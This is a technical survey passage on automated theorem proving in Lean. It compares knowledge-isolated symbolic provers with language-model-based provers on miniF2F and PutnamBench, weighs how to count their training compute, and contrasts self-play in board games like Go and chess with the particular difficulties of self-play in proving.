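*Nazrin* (Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean prover that meets the definition of knowledge isolation. Its network has at most 11 million parameters, starts from random weights, and trains only on formal proofs. It takes each goal as a graph instead of a line of text.

Nazrin chooses from a small set of tactics, each with a finite number of possible arguments. Ordinary Lean tactics can require an expression of any length, such as a number that satisfies an equation. Nazrin instead leaves a placeholder for a later step to fill in. For example, to prove that there is a number x with x ≥ 2, it can leave x open and then apply the fact that every number is at least as large as itself, which forces x to be 2. This partly avoids the need to invent expressions, a problem that limited the HOList provers.

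To get training data, Aniva and colleagues converted human proofs from Lean's standard library and Mathlib into simple steps. The conversion worked for about 58% of the theorems they tried. They then ordered the theorems by dependence, trained their prover, Nazrin, on one slice of about 10,000, and tested it on the next. With 15 seconds per theorem, Nazrin proved 57% of a sample from the standard library and 34% from Mathlib.

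These figures are not comparable with miniF2F scores. Aniva and colleagues gave Nazrin perfect premise selection, which makes library theorems much easier to prove. They did not test it on miniF2F, where it would probably do badly because contest problems contain many numbers and its network does not process them.

A better isolated prover could use ViaLean or `grind` as a tactic, so ViaLean's 50.0% is a floor for what isolated provers can achieve on miniF2F today. How much a network trained only on formal material would add is unknown.

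### The gap in points, odds and years

The next table compares the best published scores in Lean for symbolic provers and provers built on language models. The delay is the time since provers built on language models first reached the current best score for symbolic provers.

| Date | Language models | Symbolic | Gap in points | Ratio of odds | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2021 | 29.2% | 18.0% | 11.2 | 1.9 | Not measurable |
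| Jul 2024 | 54.5% | 18.0% | 36.5 | About 5 | At least 2 years 10 months |
| Jul 2025 | 99.6% | 18.0% | 81.6 | About 1,100 | At least 3 years 10 months |
| Oct 2026 | 99.6% | 50.0% | 49.6 | 243 | At least 2 years 3 months |

The delay for 2021 can't be measured because Zheng and colleagues published both scores together with the benchmark. For October 2026, the reference point is again InternLM2-StepProver's score from July 2024. Jiang and colleagues list only selected results, so another prover may have passed 50% earlier, which would make the delay longer. Differences in the number of attempts hardly affect the delay, since DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL had reached 50.0% with just 32 proofs per problem by August 2024, one month later. Using NanoProof instead of ViaLean also changes little, giving a gap of 48.8 points, an odds ratio of 235, and the same delay.

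Since 2021, the gap has grown slightly more than fourfold in percentage points and nearly 130-fold in odds. The odds ratio grows so fast because it depends on how few problems the stronger prover fails to solve. ViaLean solves half the problems, so its odds are 1. Compared with ViaLean, a prover that solves 90% would have an odds ratio of 9, one that solves 99% would have 99, and Seed-Prover, which fails on one problem, has 243. Going from 90% to Seed-Prover's 99.6% adds less than 10 percentage points but multiplies the odds ratio by 27.

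A ratio based on one failure is also very imprecise. If the 244 problems were a random sample of similar problems, a 95% confidence interval for Seed-Prover's true odds would run from about 40 to nearly 10,000. The data support a very large gap in odds, much larger than in 2021, but not a figure as precise as 243.

Measuring the gap in percentage points has the opposite weakness. Because the symbolic provers score 50%, the gap cannot exceed 50 points, and it is already 49.6. Language models have become much better at proving theorems since July 2025, but this measure can no longer show the improvement.

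The gap has shrunk by all three measures since July 2025 because ViaLean improved on the tidy baseline. Some of the earlier gap was probably due to a lack of effort, since the tidy baseline is a simple program and for several years hardly anyone seems to have tried to beat it in Lean by symbolic search alone.

The delay is easier to interpret than the odds ratio, and it does not depend on the last few problems. Language-model-based provers went from 54.5% to 99.6% in about a year, so the current gap of nearly 50 points corresponds to about one year of their progress, plus more than a year when the benchmark had no room for further gains. Symbolic provers will not necessarily reach 99.6% in a year, because the fast rise probably owed a lot to stronger base models, which an isolated prover cannot use.

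### What a saturated benchmark can still measure

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) omits miniF2F from its tests because current models have essentially saturated it. The benchmark remains useful for comparing small or inexpensive provers. The smaller version of Pythagoras-Prover, with 4 billion parameters, solves 86.1% of the problems in 32 attempts, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion, solves 82.4%. More attempts help little at this level. Goedel-Prover-V2, another open prover, solves only about ten more problems with 8,192 attempts than with 32.

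Leang and colleagues tried to make the benchmark harder by changing its problems. They had a language model write five variants of each, for example by generalizing a statement or changing its numbers, and kept the two that differed most from the original. The resulting test, MiniF2F-ALF, has 488 problems. A prover that had memorized solutions to the originals should do worse on it.

Every prover tested did slightly worse on the new statements. With 32 attempts, the larger Pythagoras-Prover fell from 89.8% to 85.0%, Goedel-Prover-V2 from 88.1% to 83.6%, and the smaller Pythagoras-Prover from 86.1% to 83.2%. Memorization of exact problems therefore explains at most a small part of these scores. The drop of 3 to 5 points is also hard to interpret, because Leang and colleagues checked that the new statements were well formed, which does not guarantee that they are true, and had trained their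 own provers on variants produced in a similar way.

Scores from different years are also harder to compare because Lean and the problems have changed. The scores from 2021 and 2022 are for Lean 3, which Lean 4 has since replaced. Leang and colleagues used Lean 4.9 and problems corrected by the developers of Kimina-Prover, while Kripner and Straka used Lean 4.27 and AlphaProof's corrected set. Newer versions of Lean have better automation, which especially helps symbolic provers.

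Correcting a benchmark can raise scores by making impossible problems solvable, or lower them by removing mistakes that made problems too easy. Besides the mismatches that Ospanov and colleagues found in miniF2F, Jiang and colleagues describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks and their variants that confirmed 398 flaws in the formal statements. Some statements were false, and others were trivially true. Such flaws could easily account for a gap of a few points, but not one of 50.

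### PutnamBench

University-level problems separate the provers much more clearly. The Lean version of PutnamBench now has 672 problems, according to Tsoukalas and colleagues. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives its leaderboard as of January 2026. Here are the results for provers that also have a miniF2F score, together with Pythagoras-Prover's later result:

| Prover | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
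|---|---|---|
| ABEL | 41.3% | 7 (1.0%) |
| Self-play Theorem Prover | 67.6% | 8 (1.2%) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 47 (7.0%) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 92.6% | 86 (12.8%) |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 93.0% | 93 (13.8%) |
| HILBERT | 99.2% | 462 (68.8%) |
| Seed-Prover | 99.6% | 329 (49.0%) |

Provers that score in the top 7 points of miniF2F vary widely on PutnamBench. Pythagoras-Prover and Seed-Prover have similar scores on miniF2F, the easier benchmark, but Seed-Prover solves more than three times as many PutnamBench problems. A weaker prover can solve two thirds of miniF2F and almost none of PutnamBench.

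Kripner and Straka tested NanoProof only on miniF2F and acknowledge that it is not strong enough for PutnamBench. Its miniF2F score is between those of ABEL and the Self-play Theorem Prover, so it would probably solve about 1% of the Putnam problems. Xu gives no PutnamBench score for ViaLean.

Logical Intelligence reports in *Aleph prover* that its commercial system, Aleph Prover, solved all 672 problems in August 2026. It averaged about six hours per proof and typically broke a proof into 18 lemmas. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes another system with a perfect score, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Its proofs still passed when the benchmark moved to a newer version of Lean in September.

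Moalla and colleagues got nearly the same result with a much simpler system, h1. A general language model edits a Lean file, reads the errors, and keeps revising until a checker accepts the proof. When an attempt gets too long, the model summarizes what it has tried and starts again from the current file. The program doesn't tell the model how to divide up a problem. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 problems, and it solved the last two after their statements were corrected. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheaper open model, it solved 598. At this level, a prover needs a very capable general model, but it no longer needs a network trained specifically to write proofs.

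Perfect scores are slightly harder to interpret than they look because some of the original statements were wrong. When Aleph Prover had solved 668 problems, Logical Intelligence noted that 15 of those solutions were counterexamples to the statements. Claude Opus 5's perfect score also comes from the version of the benchmark that supplies the answers, so the model only had to find the proofs.

A larger concern is that solutions to old Putnam problems are widely available. The 2025 competition is a cleaner test for models released before or shortly after it. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) reports that the prover Aristotle solved 10 of the 12 problems, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, and three other systems, including MerLean-Prover itself, solved all 12. Moalla and colleagues also solved all 12 with GPT-5.2. High scores on PutnamBench therefore do not come mainly from remembering published solutions.

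If NanoProof would solve about 1% of PutnamBench, the gap there is roughly 99 points, twice as large as on miniF2F. The odds ratio has no finite value because the best prover built on a language model has a perfect score. The delay is again about two years, since ABEL, which starts from a language model, solved 1% in 2024. This estimate is uncertain because NanoProof is only partly isolated and nobody has tested it on these problems, but it illustrates that two benchmarks can show very different gaps in points and almost the same gap in time.

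### Tests that still have room

With GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, h1 solved 90 of 100 advanced algebra problems in FATE-X and 14 of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams in FormalQualBench. MerLean-Prover had solved 10 of those 23 earlier in the year. On 100 research conjectures that mathematicians have already settled, h1 solved 78 and AlphaProof 50. Lean now has its own leaderboard for hard formalization problems. It accepts new problems as well as solutions, so it may take longer to saturate. No isolated prover appears to have a published score on any of these tests.

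Language models have also begun to contribute to research mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI released a manuscript and formal Lean proofs on the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 agents working in parallel had constructed a fluid flow, driven by a smooth force, whose velocity becomes infinite in finite time. Jiang and colleagues report that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for a solution, called the problem "apparently" settled that month but had not yet completed its evaluation. Moalla and colleagues tried 236 open problems with h1 and settled eight, including the existence of a particular highly entangled quantum state. Formalizing known results has also become faster. Anthropic's Claude models formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days with occasional human direction. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 650,000-line formalization of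 the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which one researcher finished in two weeks by directing Claude models. Success on open problems is not yet routine. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tests models on 82 open problems in mathematics and other theoretical sciences, and AI reviewers judged that the best model had solved 14% of them on average.

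## Comparing provers by computing cost

Isolated provers may score lower because they lack knowledge, or because they have been trained with little computation. Kripner and Straka compared several provers and estimated that AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as much computation as NanoProof, with fully isolated provers at the low end of the range. These ratios depend heavily on what one counts. HyperTree Proof Search used about 120 times as much as NanoProof under one reasonable counting rule, and perhaps only 4 times as much under another.

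### From processor-days to operations

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers usually report how many processors they used and for how long, so Kripner and Straka multiply that time by the processor's peak speed. For example, Gloeckle, Limperg and colleagues (2024), in *ABEL*, trained a prover on only a few hundred examples, using the equivalent of 96 days on one A100. The A100 is an Nvidia processor with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. The total is therefore

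$$96 \text{ days} \times 86{,}400\ \tfrac{\text{seconds}}{\text{day}} \times 312 \times 10^{12}\ \tfrac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{second}} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOPs}$$

This overstates the work done, because a processor reaches its peak speed only when all its arithmetic units are constantly busy, but they often wait for data from memory, for other processors, or for the proof assistant to run a tactic.

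A more direct method, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies to language models, uses the size of the network and the amount of training:

$$C \approx 6NT$$

Running the network takes about two operations per parameter and token, one multiplication and one addition. A search that only runs the network therefore takes about 2NT operations, where N is the number of parameters active for each token and T is the number of tokens. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter and token.

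The two methods give similar estimates for NanoProof's training on web text and human proofs. Training a network with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens needs about 6 × 10^19 FLOPs, and the hardware time gives 7.3 × 10^19. The estimates can differ much more when a prover learns from its own attempts. AlphaProof did this for 80,000 days of processor time on TPUs, Google's AI processors, which could have performed 6.3 × 10^24 operations in that time. According to Hubert and colleagues, the network was updated a million times, each time on 4,096 examples. Even if every example was as long as the longest inputs in pretraining, these updates would account for only about 1% of that capacity. Most of the rest went to searching for proofs, and there is no published figure for how busy the processors were during the search.

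### The estimates

All but one of the totals below come from Kripner and Straka. The exception, for the HOList prover trained without human proofs, comes from applying their method to the hardware that Bansal and colleagues report. ReProver, from *LeanDojo* (2023), is a language-model-based prover that looks up relevant theorems before it writes a tactic.

| Prover | miniF2F score | Estimated FLOPs | What the estimate covers |
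|---|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | 50.8% | 3.8 × 10^20 | Training and final test |
| HOList prover without human proofs | Not tested | 4.3 × 10^20 | Training on graphics processors |
| ReProver | 26.5% | 1.3 × 10^21 | Base model, training and test |
| ABEL | 41.3% | 2.6 × 10^21 | Training after the base model |
| HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% | 3.4 × 10^22 | Training on its own proofs |
| BFS-Prover | 73.0% | At least 7.6 × 10^23 | Base model only |
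| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | About 10^25 | Guess based on size and method |
| AlphaProof | 99.6% | 2.4 × 10^25 | Translating problems, training and test |

BFS-Prover's total comes from the 6NT formula, with N = 7 billion parameters and T = 18 trillion tokens. Most of the other totals are based on hardware running at peak speed, so the table probably understates how much more computing BFS-Prover used. The figure for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is the least reliable because its developers have not disclosed their computing budget.

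Two of the estimates need small corrections. Kripner and Straka use 1,260 A100-days for HyperTree Proof Search, but Lample and colleagues list 1,360 for the version that scored 41.0%, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10^22. Kripner and Straka also count 10 TPU-days as AlphaProof's base training, but Hubert and colleagues give that figure for the later training on human proofs in Mathlib and leave pretraining out of their budget.

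Based on published details, AlphaProof's pretraining took roughly 1.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. The part of the network that reads the input has about 1.2 billion parameters, judging by its layers, and processed 12 trillion tokens. The part that writes the output has about 2 billion parameters and processed 3 trillion tokens. Pretraining accounts for half a percent of AlphaProof's total compute, but is over 300 times the total compute used for NanoProof.

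### Time spent on ordinary processors

The HOList prover trained for five days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia processor. At each processor's peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, that comes to 4.3 × 10^20 FLOPs. The true number is probably much lower, because the network is small and unlikely to have used the processors' full speed.

This figure also leaves out the search for proofs, which took more than 25 years of CPU time. Converting that time into FLOPs would add little. Even at 100 billion operations per second, which is generous for one CPU core, it would come to 8 × 10^19, less than a fifth of the figure for the V100s. But even unlimited graphics processors would not remove the need for CPU time, because the search has to run tactics in HOL Light. Bansal and colleagues report that running a tactic can take up to half a second, whereas the network needs a few milliseconds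 to make a prediction.

The same problem affects provers in Lean. Lample and colleagues ran 200 copies of their prover, each with 48 CPU cores for Lean. If all of them ran throughout the roughly six days of training, they used about 150 core-years of CPU time. A fair comparison therefore has to report CPU time as well as FLOPs.

### What to charge to a prover

Pretraining is the largest disputed part of a prover's compute total. Even for ReProver, a small system, it accounts for about three quarters. Training ReProver took 1.3 × 10^20 FLOPs and testing it took 1.7 × 10^20, but it started from ByT5 Small, a Google language model that took an estimated 10^21 to pretrain. ABEL also started from a language model, but its total leaves out the pretraining. Kripner and Straka's claim that NanoProof used a seventh as much compute as ABEL therefore compares NanoProof's full total with only part of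 ABEL's.

One could argue for dividing the compute used to train a base model among the many projects that build on it. For BFS-Prover's share to fall to NanoProof's total, 2,000 projects would have to split that compute equally. Dividing it makes sense for a laboratory planning its budget, which can download an open model for free. It makes less sense for measuring what text pretraining contributes, because each project gets the full benefit of the model however many others use it, while a prover trained from scratch gets none.

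Translated problems raise the same issue. AlphaProof's developers used 100,000 TPU-days for autoformalization, or about 10^17 FLOPs for each of their 80 million formal statements. NanoProof practiced on 97,000 statements that others had prepared using an undisclosed amount of compute. If each had required as much compute as one of AlphaProof's, the collection would have taken 9.6 × 10^21 FLOPs, 25 times NanoProof's reported total. The actual figure was probably lower, since people wrote some of the statements by hand and AlphaProof's translation process was unusually elaborate. But even at a twenty-fifth of AlphaProof's compute per statement, including the collection would double NanoProof's total.

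*Introspective X Training* (2026) deals with a similar case, in which a helper model annotates the training data for another model. The total there is

$$6N_{\text{train}}T_{\text{train}} + 2N_{\text{ann}}T_{\text{ann}}$$

where the second term is the cost of running the helper. Applied to autoformalization, this rule would charge a prover for the translations but not for the pretraining of the model that wrote them. This still leaves out a lot for AlphaProof, whose translator was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

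Published budgets leave out most failed and repeated experiments. Kripner and Straka ran NanoProof's practice phase three times and chose the network with the best validation score, but their total covers only one run. Counting all three raises the total from 3.8 × 10^20 to 8.8 × 10^20 FLOPs, which still excludes the earlier experiments they used to choose settings. AlphaProof's figure for autoformalization, by contrast, covers the whole project.

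Human labor is harder to count. Mathlib contains more than 255,000 formal proofs, and every Lean prover in the table learned from it or used its theorems. Lample and colleagues mention that formalizing the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took over 20 person-years. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand to start training AlphaProof's translator. ViaLean has no network and used no FLOPs for training, yet it solves only two fewer problems than NanoProof. People's work on Lean's tactics took the place of training, and FLOP counts don't include that work.

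### Search at test time

AlphaProof's total includes 500 TPU-days of computing for each of the 244 test problems, or 40% of the whole. Most of that had little effect on miniF2F:

| Computing per problem | miniF2F | Historical IMO problems | Held-out Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
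| 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing AlphaProof's computing time from two minutes to 500 days, a factor of 360,000, lets it solve only eight more miniF2F problems but doubles its score on the Putnam problems. Reporting a single computing total for AlphaProof therefore makes it seem to use far more computing than it needs on miniF2F, the easy benchmark.

Training and search can also replace each other to some extent. At two minutes per problem, AlphaProof's whole miniF2F test takes 2.7 × 10^19 FLOPs. NanoProof's final test took 6.1 × 10^19, more than twice as much, and solved about half as many problems. AlphaProof needs less search because of the compute already used to train it. Whether training or search uses more compute overall depends on how many problems people give the prover. At 500 TPU-days per problem, search uses as much compute as training and autoformalization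 together after 360 problems. At two minutes per problem, it does so after 130 million problems.

Most comparisons avoid these questions by giving every prover the same number of attempts. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), for example, limits each one to 32. But *EvolProver* (2025) reports that provers that reason before answering use over 6,000 tokens per attempt, while the others use under 700. With 32 attempts each, a reasoning prover with 32 billion parameters would use about 40 times as much computing as a non-reasoning one with 7 billion.

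### How the ranking changes

The next table compares the same provers under two counting rules. The "own training" rule counts only the computing that the developers used for training and preparing data. The "everything" rule adds the computing behind borrowed models and data, and the computing used for testing. It counts NanoProof's translated problems at the amount of computing AlphaProof used per statement. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is missing because its computing total is a guess.

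| Prover | Own training | Rank | Everything | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 2 |
| NanoProof | 3.2 × 10^20 | 2 | About 10^22 | 4 |
| HOList prover without human proofs | 4.3 × 10^20 | 3 | 4.3 × 10^20 | 1 |
| ABEL | 2.6 × 10^21 | 4 | More than 2.6 × 10^21 | 3 or lower |
| HyperTree Proof Search | 3.8 × 10^22 | 5 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 5 |
| BFS-Prover | Not disclosed | – | At least 7.6 × 10^23 | 6 |
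| AlphaProof | 1.4 × 10^25 | 6 | More than 2.4 × 10^25 | 7 |

The total for HyperTree Proof Search includes another 50 A100-days of training on human proofs. ABEL's rank under the second rule is uncertain because the figure for its base model's training compute is missing. If that model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on more than about 0.8 trillion tokens, ABEL's total would be higher than HyperTree Proof Search's.

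The HOList prover, the only isolated one here, moves from third-lowest computing cost to lowest because it borrowed no model and no translated problems. NanoProof drops from second to fourth. Its rank depends on the cost of its translated problems, but it would rank ahead of the HOList prover only if they cost less than about 1/200 of AlphaProof's cost per statement.

The second rule is better for comparing isolated provers with others, even though its numbers are rough. The first rule omits the computing used to learn from text, even though that learning contributes to a prover's results.

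### Lack of knowledge and lack of investment

Isolated provers have used far less computing than the strongest provers by any of these measures. BFS-Prover's base model alone took about 1,800 times as much as the HOList prover, and AlphaProof took about 55,000 times as much. The largest isolated training run described so far appears to be that of the randomly initialized geometry network that Chervonyi and colleagues compared with a pretrained one. Training its 3.3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens took about 4 × 10^21 FLOPs, less than 1% of the computing used for BFS-Prover's base model.

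The low scores of isolated provers therefore reflect too little knowledge and too little computing, and the published results don't show how much each contributes. Nor do they show that more computing would be enough, since extra training helps little once a prover has run out of useful problems. Lample and colleagues trained one version of HyperTree Proof Search for 230 A100-days and another for 1,620, on the same kinds of theorems. With seven times the computing, the score rose from 38.9% to 40.6%, or about four more problems solved.

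The provers that used more computing did not always score higher. NanoProof outscores HyperTree Proof Search although it used less computing under both rules. It came four years later and had a newer version of Lean with better tactics, a corrected benchmark and a large collection of translated problems to train on. An isolated prover built today would also benefit from the better tactics, so the HOList result from 2019 probably understates what 4 × 10^20 FLOPs can achieve now.

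### An experiment with equal budgets

Kripner and Straka call it an open question whether small models with classical search can compete with large language models at equal compute. No published large-scale study appears to have given a prover trained from scratch and one built on a language model the same total compute. Experiments comparing pretrained networks with randomly initialized ones come closest, but the pretrained networks received extra training.

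A proper test would give two provers the same total amount of computation, including any pretraining. Both would start from random weights. One would train only on formal proofs, including those it finds itself, while the other would use part of its computation to train on ordinary text first. Both would use the same proof assistant, tactics, theorem statements and limit on CPU time. The researchers would choose the best network size for each prover separately, with the same number of trial runs, because a size that suits one could handicap the other.

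Suppose the budget is 10^22 FLOPs and the isolated network has 1 billion parameters. If half the budget goes to training and half to search, the network can train on about 830 billion tokens and process 2.5 trillion during search. The human proof steps that NanoProof learned from contain at most 200 million tokens, so almost all of the isolated prover's training material would have to come from its own proofs. It would need a very large supply of theorems to attempt.

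The theorems that the prover trained from scratch practices on should come from formal libraries or from a program that derives them from axioms. If a language model wrote them, the prover would benefit from that model's pretraining, but its budget would not include the compute used for that pretraining. A third prover could practice on translated problems to measure how much they help, with the compute used to produce them counted in its budget.

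Each prover in the test should get the same number of FLOPs per problem instead of the same number of attempts. The problems should be newer than all the training text, to rule out memorized solutions.

The researchers would also have to repeat the comparison at several computing budgets. If the isolated prover always needs about ten times as much computing to reach a given score, a wealthy developer could do without knowledge of text. If its scores level off while the other prover's keep rising, more computing will not close the gap. A comparison at a single budget can't distinguish these cases, and one at a small budget could be misleading, because pretraining helped larger networks more in both GPT-f and Magnushammer.

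A budget of 10^22 FLOPs per prover takes about 930 A100-days at 40% of peak speed, which is less than Lample and colleagues used in 2022. A budget of 10^24 FLOPs would take about 93,000 A100-days, which is more than most universities can afford but far less than Google DeepMind used for AlphaProof.

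## Why self-play overtook human data in board games, and how proving differs

Board games are the main reason to hope that more computing power would let isolated provers catch up. In Go, a program that learned only by playing against itself beat the best programs that had started from human games. The same method then beat the strongest hand-written programs in chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It works in these games because the program always has an opponent of its own strength and every game produces a result. Provers have no such opponent, and most known substitutes draw on human mathematics. AlphaProof, the most ambitious attempt to apply the method to proving, worked very well, but it started from human text, so it leaves open whether self-play could replace that text.

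### AlphaGo Zero

The first versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by learning to predict the moves in 100,000 games by strong amateurs (Quanta Magazine, 2017), then improved by playing against themselves. In March 2016 one of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

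AlphaGo Zero used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe two training runs, both from random weights. The first lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months, and at the end of the run it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. The second run used a network with twice as many layers and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. That version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

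The 100–0 result is weaker evidence about the value of human data than it seems, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on identical data, two design changes each added about 600 Elo points (a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning). The final AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points ahead of AlphaGo Lee, so the new design could account for most of the lead.

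They also trained the new network on human games alone, from an online Go server. It predicted the human move 60.4% of the time, a record then. At first it played better than the self-taught network, but within 24 hours of training the self-taught network was beating it. The human-trained network was still better at predicting professionals' moves, so the self-taught one had apparently found a different and stronger way to play.

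That test compares pure imitation with pure self-play. Provers built on language models usually learn from human text first and then from practice, so the Go program most like them is AlphaGo Master, which had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, and this is the most relevant result for provers. The match doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human games, because AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed board features and fast simulated games, which AlphaGo Zero did not.

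### AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero still had one advantage specific to Go. The rules are the same when the board is rotated or reflected, so the program could turn each position into eight. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues dropped this trick and applied a single algorithm, AlphaZero, to three games:

| Game | Training time | Overtook | Final match |
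|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Lee, after 30 hours | Won 61% of games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

The times are short because 5,000 of Google's TPUs played the training games in parallel.

AlphaZero learned by self-play and beat two champion programs, Stockfish at chess and Elmo at shogi, although it examined only 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. Both opponents evaluated positions with rules that experts had written and tuned, so these results show that self-play can beat hand-written knowledge. Only Go has a direct comparison between self-play and learning from human games, because neither Stockfish nor Elmo was a network trained on such games.

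AlphaZero also needed a separate network for each game, and its chess network could not play Go. A general prover, by contrast, needs one network that covers number theory, analysis and the other areas of mathematics.

### How self-play keeps improving

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs move probabilities, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. A search then explores possible continuations, favoring moves that have led to good positions, that have high probability under p, and that it has seldom tried. The share of the search given to each move defines a second set of probabilities, π, which usually favors much stronger moves than p does.

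Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but 800 of the 1,600 simulated continuations go through it because it keeps leading to good positions. Then π for that move is 50%, and training pushes the network's 10% toward 50%. Training minimizes

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi \cdot \log p + c\|\theta\|^2$$

where z is the actual result of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The first term corrects the network's estimate of the result, the second moves its probabilities toward those of the search, and the third discourages very large weights θ. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

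The search gives the network a lot to learn from. AlphaGo Zero's final network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched. Earlier Go programs that learned by self-play without this kind of search in their training reached only a weak amateur level.

The program also meets an opponent of exactly its own strength at every stage. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe it as its own teacher, since the quality of its practice games rises with its skill. Information theory shows why an even match is useful. If a player wins with probability q, the result of a game carries

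$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when q is 0.5 but only about 0.01 bits when q is 0.001. A beginner who plays only against champions learns almost nothing from losing, whereas two equal beginners learn something from every game.

Every game also ends. AlphaGo Zero's training games stopped after at most 722 moves, and a simple scoring rule then determined the winner, so even the first games, in which both sides moved at random, were useful training data.

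### Practicing without an opponent

A theorem doesn't get harder as the prover gets better. A prover trained on a fixed set of problems eventually solves some every time and fails at the rest every time, and it learns little from either.

To address this, Hubert and colleagues wrote a program for AlphaProof that favors practice problems the prover has rarely tried or has solved in only some of its recent attempts. After each failure, the prover also searches more on its next attempt at the same problem, up to a limit.

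This keeps the difficulty about right as long as the collection contains suitable problems. AlphaProof eventually proved or disproved all but a small fraction of its training statements, so it had learned well but had little left to learn from. Self-play in Go has no comparable end point short of perfect play, because the opponent improves along with the player.

A prover that invents its own problems could in principle avoid running out of them. Minimo invents its own problems, though so far only at the level of textbook exercises.

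### Starting positions

Every game of Go starts from an empty board, and self-play reaches all the other positions from there. Hubert and colleagues point out that proving has no universal starting position.

The axioms may look like one, because every theorem follows from them. But the number of theorems grows far too quickly to explore. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, illustrate this with a deliberately silly example. Start with k true statements, and at each step join all pairs of statements from the previous step with "and". Ignoring small factors, the number of statements after j steps is

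$$k^{2^j}$$

Starting from ten statements, six steps give about 10^64 theorems, none of which adds anything to the original ten. Chess has about 10^47 positions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards).

The remedy that has worked best is to give the prover millions of different starting points. AlphaProof got them by translating problems into Lean. On a test of 50 IMO problems, its translator got 81% right in algebra and 77% in number theory, but only 33% in combinatorics. AlphaProof is also weakest at combinatorics. Poor translations may be part of the reason, although combinatorics could also be harder to prove in Lean.

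The remedy covers only the kinds of mathematics that people have written down, and it depends on a language model. Random deduction from axioms needs neither human-written mathematics nor a language model, but outside geometry it has produced mostly simple or pointless theorems.

### An unlimited set of moves

A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, or passes. AlphaZero's network can assign a probability to every possible move, and the program uses the rules to determine which ones are legal. In Lean, a tactic can be any text, so no network can list them all.

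AlphaProof's network writes a few tactics for each goal, and the search considers only those. If the search keeps returning to a goal, the network writes more. It does this whenever

$$n \le C N^{\alpha}$$

where N is the number of visits to the goal, n is the number of times the network has already written tactics for it, and C and α are constants. With C = 1 and α = 1/2, for example, a goal gets about 10 rounds of suggestions in its first 100 visits and about 100 rounds in its first 10,000. Promising goals therefore get a wider range of ideas. The program also merges tactics that lead to the same result, to avoid exploring it twice.

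Sampling works well for a network that can already write sensible tactics. A network with random weights would produce gibberish, as Lample and colleagues noted, and more samples would hardly help. AlphaProof learned from human-written text and proofs how to write tactics. The HOList provers and Nazrin avoid the problem by choosing from a short list of tactics, which limits the new expressions they can generate.

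### Attempts that never finish

Like theorem provers, Go programs get no reward until the end, but every game ends, whereas a search for a proof can continue forever. A search stopped without a proof doesn't reveal whether the statement was false, the proof was very long, or the next tactic would have finished it. AlphaGo Zero learned from the loser's moves as well as the winner's, while AlphaProof discards failed attempts and trains only on complete proofs and disproofs.

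Letting the prover disprove statements recovers some of the lost information. AlphaProof picks at random whether to prove or disprove each practice problem, so it can still get a proof from a false statement by proving its negation. Disproving doesn't help when a theorem is true but too hard to prove.

AlphaProof also estimates how close it is to finishing. Each tactic costs one point, so the value V of a goal is minus the number of tactics it still needs. If a tactic splits a goal in two, only the longer branch counts. For example, two goals that need 3 and 10 tactics have a combined value of −10 rather than −13. This encourages the prover to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. The search converts the value into a score

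$$Q = \gamma^{-V-1}$$

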